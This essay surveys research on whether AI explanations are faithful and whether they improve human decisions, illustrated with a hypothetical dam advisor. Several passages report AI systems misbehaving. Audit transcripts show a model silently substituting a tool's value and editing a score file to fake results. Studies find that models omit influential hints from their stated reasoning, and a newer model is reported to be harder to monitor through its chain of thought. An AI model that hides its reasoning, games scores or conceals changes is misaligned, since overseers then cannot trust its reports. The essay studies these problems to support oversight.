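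The explanation in this example is plausible, meaning it convinces people, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't reflect how the system reached its advice. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. An explanation can be faithful even when the advice is wrong, and it is then especially valuable because it exposes the mistake.

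Nobody can directly observe how a large model reaches a decision, so every test of an explanation's faithfulness measures a proxy for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A company that claims its explanations are valid, as EASA's EXP-17 requires, should therefore state which test it used.

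### Stand-in models

One way to explain a complicated model is to train a simple model to imitate it and use the simple one as the explanation. LIME does this for one case at a time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the simple model can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

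The errors may also occur where they do the most harm. Suppose the dam's records cover 1,000 mornings, 40 of them with a storm on the way. The stand-in "release if the reservoir is more than 90% full" could match the advisor on all 960 ordinary mornings and on none of the 40 before a storm, and it would still agree with the advisor 96% of the time.

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so a stand-in can agree perfectly with the original model and still be unfaithful to it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal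 history. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race. Its formula is secret, so outsiders can't read it to find out.

### Reasons composed after the choice

A language model's stated reason may have played no part in its choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a question and short profiles of several candidate answers. Without being asked, the models explained what a rejected candidate lacked in 20.8% of cases. Asking them directly raised this to 72.5%, but the accuracy of their choices stayed at about 68%.

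About 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the fact described as missing was in the profile. Software can catch such errors by searching the input. At the dam, it could reject the sentence "There is no forecast for the tributary" if the forecast was in the data. A true reason that had no effect on the choice is harder to catch.

### True facts that mislead

An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's output. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute" for the same photograph. A person who saw only the first map would think the model had recognised a dog for good reasons.

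A designer can guard against this by also generating the case for the rejected option. At the dam, heavy rain could appear in the cases for both releasing and holding water, so the operator would know that the rain alone doesn't determine the choice.

An explanation may also leave out a fact about the system itself. COMPAS doesn't take account of how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the seriousness of the crime won't add it. Likewise, the dam operator won't correct for a sticking gate if she assumes the advisor already accounts for it. Checking whether each sentence of an explanation is true can't reveal such an omission, so the explanation should also list important factors that the system does not use.

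### Should the model itself be readable?

Rudin proposes that we stop explaining black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow) and, for high-stakes decisions, use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to correct errors in the data.

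Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the forms would contain a mistake.

The best reply to Rudin is that for some tasks, no readable model is as accurate as an opaque one. She accepts that such tasks could exist, but had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where readability is harder to define. A list of three rules is unlikely to match a neural network at reading radar images or a doctor's notes.

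An advisor often contains both kinds of task. At the dam, anyone can read the rule "release if the risk of overtopping exceeds 0.20", but not the weather model that estimates the risk. Rudin's argument is convincing for the rule, because putting it inside a neural network would gain the designer little and lose a faithful explanation of that part of the system.

The company Guide Labs claims that even language models can be partly readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through a layer of labelled concepts before it produces text. The contributions of these concepts and an unlabelled remainder add up exactly to the model's score for each possible output. In the company's own tests, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which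 used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training.

That is a smaller sacrifice than many people would expect, but the comparison is with small models, not the strongest ones. The exact sum also covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers determined that a concept such as "flood" applied. And the concept library has over 33,000 entries, so software must still select a few to show the reader, and that selection could again mislead.

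### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, looks like a direct record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is one by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
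3. If the answer switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of planting cues to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such cues regularly changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard academic tests. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be false.

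Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
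| An answer in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The first two rows are the most worrying for an advisor. A language model at the dam could advise "hold" again at 09:00 because its own 06:00 advice is in the record, or because the operator mentioned that she would prefer to hold, and then give only the weather as its reason. A developer could test for this by removing the earlier advice and the operator's remark and running the system again.

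Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but the prompts could also explain it, since they asked the model to select one answer, not to justify it at length. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

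The exact rates deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young's rates also depended on the grading method. For expert-opinion hints, the rate was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% when an automatic method accepted any recognisable mention of it.

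*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also describes unfaithful reasoning on questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. At the dam, a developer could ask whether releasing water is safer than holding it, then ask separately whether holding it is safer than releasing it. If the model answers "yes" to both, at least one of its arguments can't be the real basis for its advice. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely.

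### What does the hint test miss?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text must leave out most of a model's calculations. They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases.

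In one test, researchers replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. In another, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. In some models, over half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one of these tests.

They also generated many answers to each question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. This supports their view that the model could have mentioned the hint but often left it out for brevity. More attempts made little difference for hints in hidden data or visual marks, so brevity doesn't explain every omission.

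The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one matters to researchers who want to know how a model works, but it is less reassuring to the dam operator, who reads one explanation rather than sixteen. If the advice depends on a colleague's opinion and the explanation mentions only rain, she will misjudge the advice either way.

There is also evidence that explanations by language models contain real information about those models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even for the best models, though, the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

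Rastogi's experiment tests a contrastive explanation more directly. If a model rejected a candidate because its profile gave no date of death, the software added a sentence with such a date and asked the model again. As a control, it added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With three models and four options, when only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one.

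That suggests that some stated reasons affect the choice. But the result was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three models when they had six options. The most robust finding was that adding even an irrelevant sentence to a profile made the model more likely to choose it if the model had criticised that profile than if it had not mentioned it. A developer who tests the dam's advisor by supplying a "missing" tributary forecast should therefore also test an irrelevant fact of the same length, or the test may measure only the effect of adding text.

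Advice can also change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If the dam's advisor switches from "release" to "hold" after one altered run, the alteration may not have caused the switch. The developer needs to run each version of the input many times and compare how often each piece of advice appears.

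### Can people still read the reasoning of the newest models?

All these tests assume that a model's reasoning appears in text that people can follow. For some new models, that text has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. The model's more detailed documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

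The finding comes largely from tests designed to provoke the problem, and OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Monitoring a model for misbehaviour is different from judging its flood advice, and a model that is hard to monitor can still give a sound reason for releasing water. But a water authority that installs a newer model can't assume that results about older models' explanations still apply.

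Explanations may become harder to check. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

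### Reading a model's internal states

Another approach is to look inside the model while it works. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. The tool estimates how a small change in those numbers affects the state at the final layer, h_final, from which the model chooses its words. It averages this effect over later positions in the text and over a thousand sample texts:

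J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an internal state by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to use, now or later. The averaging picks out ideas that the model could express in many situations, not only the next word in one sentence.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was high on the tool's list. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The tool therefore finds patterns that influence what the model writes rather than merely accompany it.

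The researchers also applied the lens to transcripts from safety audits. In one, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The words "hiding" and "secret" appeared in the lens around that point. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false figures.

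The first case resembles a problem an advisor might have. If the dam's advisor treated a gauge as unreliable and silently substituted its own estimate, its change report would give the operator a figure that no instrument had measured. The substitution might be right, but she would need to know about it. An alert based on internal states could prompt someone to compare the figure with the gauge's log.

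Gurnee and colleagues decline to call the method sufficient for monitoring a model, for several reasons. The lens detects only concepts that have a single-word name in the model's vocabulary. It lists these words without grammar. For the dam, the list might include "gauge", "flood" and "release" without showing whether the gauge reading was a reason for or against the release. Some lists make no sense to readers. Well-practised calculations can also bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, so a habit such as recommending releases every April might not show up at all.

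The lens can therefore raise doubts about an explanation, but it can't show that an explanation is true. If "April" appears in the lens and the explanation mentions only rain, a developer has reason to investigate. The month may still have decided the advice even when "April" doesn't appear. The audit cases show that the method can find such problems, but they don't measure how often it would miss them. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a customer who rents a commercial model usually lacks.

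### Checking the change report and the rationale separately

A change report describes the world, so software can compare it with records. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* uses a suitable technique from research on factual accuracy, splitting a text into single claims and checking each one against a source. An action rationale describes the system, so records of the world cannot confirm it. Someone has to run the system again, inspect its scores or examine its internal states.

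Many sentences mix the two. Suppose the advisor writes: "Since 06:00 the noon inflow forecast has risen from 200 to 340 because the storm has moved towards the reservoir. I now recommend releasing, since the flood risk outweighs the lost summer water." A developer could check it as follows:

| Claim | How to check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast has risen from 200 to 340 | Compare the stored forecasts | Whether either forecast was right |
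| The storm has moved towards the reservoir | Look at radar records | Whether the movement caused the revision |
| The new forecast changed the advice | Run the system with the old forecast (the revert test) | Why the forecast mattered to the system |
| The flood risk outweighs the lost water | Compare the scores for each goal | Any goal the designers left out; a system without separate scores offers nothing to compare |

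Checking each claim also can't reveal a change that the report leaves out. To find omissions, the software has to start from the log. It can list every input that has changed since 06:00, find those that affect the advice, and confirm that the report includes them. But neither check will catch a change that never reached the log, such as the crew leaving the building site.

Checks of the rationale have a similar gap if they cover only the factors it mentions. The dementia paper describes a broader test by Javadov and colleagues, who remove or restore a whole type of input and compare the effect with the model's account of how much it relies on that input. At the dam, a developer could remove the radar images. If the advice stays the same in hundreds of past cases, a rationale that keeps citing the radar is suspect. The test is not conclusive, because another input may contain the same information.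 The developer should also remove inputs that the rationale never mentions, such as the date, which would reveal the habit of releasing water in April.

An accurate report of what has changed can make a false rationale more convincing. The operator can look out of the window and see the storm, or phone someone upstream to confirm that the river is rising. She may then also trust the system's stated reason for recommending a release, although her checks did not test it. A display could reduce this risk by separating the report from the rationale and marking which statements the software has compared with records and which it has tested by running the system again.

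## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Even a true explanation helps only if it improves what the operator does next. She may skim it, misread it, or take its length as a sign that somebody has checked the advice. Researchers have run many experiments comparing decisions made with and without explanations, and the early optimism about explanations has faded.

### What should an experiment measure?

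An experiment needs to count both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. If it measured only overreliance, meaning acceptance of bad advice, an operator who ignored the advisor completely would get a perfect score.

The share of right decisions can mislead too. Suppose the dam's advisor gives good advice on 80 mornings out of 100. There are only two options, so rejecting bad advice always leads to the right decision. The operator might respond like this:

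| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right decisions | 68 | 76 |

She makes more right decisions with explanations, but only because she agrees with the advisor more often, and she catches far less of its bad advice. Agreeing more often helps as long as the advisor is usually right. In an unusual spring when it is right only half the time, she would make 65 right decisions without explanations and 55 with them if she kept the same habits.

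Satisfaction and trust are even weaker measures. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found that people who felt a stronger connection to an AI, including more trust in it, followed its bad advice more often. They also made more correct decisions, probably because the AI was usually right. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

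In an experiment reported in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026), more confident users of an AI assistant tended to earn fewer points. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a pleasant design harms decisions. But a developer can't tell from questionnaire results alone whether explanations improve decisions.

### SAGAT, a test of what the person knows

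An operator may reject bad advice because she understands the river or because she distrusts computers, and counting her decisions doesn't show which. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests her understanding directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks her factual questions about the situation.

At the dam, the experimenter could ask one question for each of Endsley's three levels: how high the water is, whether more is coming than the reservoir can hold, and when the reservoir will be full. To test a change report, the experimenter could also ask what has changed since 06:00.

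The freeze can distract people and raise their stress, so Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues measured awareness and performance in separate experiments for *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022). In both, a person built a house in the video game Minecraft while a robot teammate gathered materials and made parts. The robot acted on its own rather than advising, but the person still needed to understand what it was doing.

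To measure awareness, the researchers had 48 people watch three episodes of about ten minutes each and answer SAGAT questions every two minutes. One episode had no explanation, another had a short phrase giving the robot's current choice of action, and the third had the full decision tree behind that choice, with the active branch highlighted.

Both explanations improved people's comprehension of the situation, and the tree also helped them predict what the robot would do next. Neither improved their perception of the situation, presumably because they could already see both players' screens.

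When 30 other people had to build the house as fast as they could, the tree no longer looked like the better explanation. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing.

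People nevertheless rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, and as a better teammate.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a cooperative robot well enough, so reading about it took more time than it saved. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after looking at the data.

The dam operator at 09:00 fits neither group, because she knows the reservoir well but not what has happened to it since 06:00. If the researchers' suggestion is right, a report of what has changed would help her more than a long explanation of how the advisor reasons about floods.

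### Overreliance in experiments from 2021 to 2024

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had found benefits when the AI was more accurate than people, but then anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

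The AI's advice improved participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. However, as Buçinca and colleagues note, the study also found that showing the AI's two most likely answers reduced overreliance in some situations.

One possible reason for these results is that people don't think about the explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which is meant to make people think, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations.

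The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the reduction slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. A design that makes people more sceptical can also lead them to reject some good advice.

Cognitive forcing would need some adjustment at the dam. If the operator had to choose at 09:00 before seeing any new information, she would rely on her memory of 06:00 and might then cling to her choice. It would make more sense to show her the change report, ask what she would do, and only then show her the recommendation.

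In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

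A maze suits explanations that people can check, because following a marked path is much easier than finding one. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, checking an explanation probably took about as much effort as reading the review or answering the question, so people had less reason to check.

At the dam, the advisor could write, "The reservoir has 4.3 million cubic metres of space left and is filling at 240 cubic metres per second, so it will be full in about five hours." The operator can easily check this with a calculator, but she can't check a chart of forty weighted inputs that way, even if the chart describes the system's calculation more completely.

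Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

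That last result is an average over many kinds of explanation, so some may still be useful. Comparing against the better of the two is also a demanding test. A water authority that has to keep a person in charge will mainly want to know whether that person does better with the advisor than without it. Still, a designer can't assume that adding an explanation will improve decisions.

### Text that changes people's minds

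In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied when people switch from their own answer to the AI's. The 283 participants each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

One group received no explanation. The other three groups each saw which facts had influenced the prediction, as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, people who read the text were "6.5x as likely" to switch as people who received no explanation.

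That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 6.5 gives odds of 2.8, which means 74% would switch. In this example, people who read the text would be about two and a half times as likely to switch.

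The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22. It comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after finding that participants hardly read the explanations. It applies to people with no experience of AI; for those with experience, the same analysis implies an odds ratio of about 1.8.

The two groups also got their AI predictions from different sources. The group without explanations took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had scripted the predictions. The text group took part later and used a real model that the researchers had deliberately weakened. Some of the difference in the groups' results may come from that change.

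The experiment is more informative about whether people switched at the right times. These are the shares of participants' choices that switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience found the text almost as convincing when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people did better at telling the two apart, but no better than participants as a whole.

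People's overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own. But they followed the AI in a third of the cases where it contradicted their correct answer, so reporting only the overall increase would make the system look more successful than it was.

Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received that explanation didn't follow the instruction. They had little reason to read closely, because in that case the AI agreed with what they had already chosen. In general, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

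When an AI advisor repeats the advice a dam operator expects, such as "release", she probably won't read far enough into the explanation to learn that a gate has jammed. The advisor should therefore report changes separately from its explanation of the advice.

### Can people learn from explanations?

An operator also needs to manage the reservoir when the advisor is out of service. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether explanations improve this kind of skill. Their 628 participants chose which of seven forms of exercise was best for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences.

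Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with an AI's help, then five more alone, except for one group that did all 24 without the AI. About 71% of the AI's recommendations were right. Some participants received "unilateral" explanations, which gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. Others received contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with one that people were likely to make.

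One fictional person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. A unilateral explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

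The percentages below are the researchers' estimates after adjusting for how well people did at the start:

| | Correct with the AI's help | Correct alone afterwards | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% (alone) | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 57% | 43% | 59% |

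People learned significantly more from the contrast with a likely choice than from a unilateral explanation, and they were not significantly less accurate while they had help. The contrast with their own choice did not teach them significantly more than the unilateral explanation, even though it addressed what they had been thinking. People also felt less competent and less in control when the AI criticised an answer they had already given.

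Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people using it chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people answering the same questions without it.

The experiment's design may explain this. Whenever the AI gave bad advice, the software compared it with an even worse option, which made the advice look good. A dam advisor could mislead the operator in the same way by comparing an excessive release with holding all the water, without mentioning a moderate release.

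People in the group whose own choices the AI criticised committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Committing first had reduced overreliance in earlier research, but it didn't here. The researchers suspect that a direct argument against a person's choice is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first.

The participants were online workers, and the last test came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would last a month or whether an experienced operator would learn anything. People who were more open to considering other views gained more from the contrast with a likely choice.

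### Should the advisor recommend anything at all?

Miller argues that explaining recommendations better is the wrong aim. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. One, Bluster, always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. The other, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. Miller thinks decision support should be more like Prudence, and calls this approach "evaluative AI".

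In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely ones without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

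A contrastive explanation supports the recommended option, whereas evaluative AI gives reasons for and against every option and lets the person choose which ones to compare. If the dam operator proposed holding the water back, the system would list the water saved for summer as a reason for doing so, and the risk that the reservoir would fill by 14:00 as a reason against. She could then ask about releasing a small amount.

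Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on an initial diagnosis did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The most successful trainees formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Software that supplies such evidence would support what good decision-makers already do.

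The proposal has difficulties, several of which Miller acknowledges. People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Weighing several options takes more effort than judging one recommendation, and the experiments on cognitive forcing suggest that people will dislike it. He intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, which would include many decisions at a dam but few in a cockpit emergency.

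Withholding the recommendation can also make decisions worse if the system is usually right. An operator may read all the evidence, give too little weight to a flood on the tributary, and choose badly, when a plain recommendation would have made her reconsider. Removing the recommendation also doesn't make the system neutral, because someone still has to decide which evidence to list first and what to leave out.

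Some experimental evidence supports informing people without making a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which giving people reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false made them rely less on a language model's wrong verdicts.

Quan and Chin built an assistant that never recommends an option. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about each, one at a time, and typing notes. On request, the assistant summarised a participant's notes and asked what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants who had the assistant made more accurate decisions, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order.

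In the main experiment, people with the assistant also uncovered more facts, although they lost points for each one. The benefit could have come from the summary, the question or the extra facts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Short summaries of the essential meaning helped more than detailed ones when the order was random, so they may also work better in change reports when the situation is chaotic.

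### The trauma-care experiment

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information alone with information plus recommendations for treating injured children. The study recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six US health systems. Unlike most participants in these experiments, they were experts at the task.

Each participant judged 12 simulated cases based on real patients. In each case, a recorded voice took about 90 seconds on average to report the accident, the vital signs and the examination findings. The participant had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other procedures. The researchers analysed only the decisions on transfusion and brain surgery.

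Three cases came with no support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the other six, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
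|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the full display clearly beat no support, and it didn't slow people down. This isn't strong evidence against Miller, because the difference in the last row, which directly tests adding recommendations, could be due to chance. The experiment was also less able to detect a benefit from information alone, because half as many cases came with information alone as with recommendations.

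The timing of the answers raises further doubt about what the recommendations contributed. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Among final answers chosen while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct with the full display, compared with 55% with information alone. Both displays showed the same things up to that point, so the recommendation for that case can't have caused the difference.

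The recommendations also changed few answers. People changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and changed to a wrong answer twice after an incorrect one. Some people waited for the recommendation before answering, so it may have influenced them too. These experts seldom gave up a correct answer for a bad recommendation, which is encouraging about overreliance, but there were too few changed answers to explain the whole benefit.

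The experiment isn't a full test of evaluative AI either. The clinicians had very little time, a situation Miller excludes, and they couldn't ask for evidence about a diagnosis of their own. The researchers had earlier shown nine emergency doctors several designs, including one that separated the evidence for and against a treatment. Six said they preferred designs that highlighted abnormal values and how the patient's measurements had changed over time. The final display marked changes in vital signs in colour, so it was a simple kind of change report.

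Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and some found that a disagreement made them stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations. Clinicians also worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation that stays in the patient's record, and a trainee expected to find overruling one harder than a senior doctor would. An operator at the dam might likewise follow advice she doubts because rejecting it would look bad in an inquiry.

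Mastrianni and colleagues also point out a tradeoff in when a system should give advice in an emergency. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it is based on less information and is less likely to be right than a later one. If the system waits, people have often already decided. In their experiment, clinicians made about half of their first choices before hearing any of the examination findings.

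If the operator has hours to spare, the sensible compromise is probably to give the changes and the evidence before the recommendation. If the reservoir is about to overflow, the advisor should give the recommendation immediately. The trauma experiment gives no reason to withhold a recommendation from an expert, and Miller doesn't argue for withholding one in an emergency.

### Persuading and informing

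An advisor that writes its explanations with a language model may be much more persuasive than its designers intended. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Those systems were meant to persuade people, and an advisor shouldn't be. But a company could unintentionally train its advisor to persuade. If the company measures success by how often operators follow the advice, and keeps the wording that scores best, it will select for persuasive wording whether or not the advice is good. Shu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on recognising AI-written text by rewarding explanations for leading people to the right answer, not for getting them to agree.

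User ratings are no protection. Miller cites research in which people became overconfident even when the explanations they received contained no useful information.

A developer can test whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them by including some bad advice. People who are informed should accept more of the good advice, less of the bad, or both, while people who are merely persuaded will accept more of each. By this measure, the text explanations in Spillner and colleagues' experiment did very little to inform people without experience of AI, who switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones.

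The dam's advisor should also write in the same tone whether releasing water is better by one point or by sixteen, and give the main reason against its advice as well as the reasons for it. If it sounds confident about a nearly equal choice, it could make the operator too sure of herself even if every sentence is accurate.

### Did the situation change while people were deciding?

Most of these experiments used situations that didn't change while participants thought about them, such as a book review, a maze, a student's grades or Natalie's fitness. In Quan and Chin's experiments, participants kept learning new facts, but those facts didn't change.

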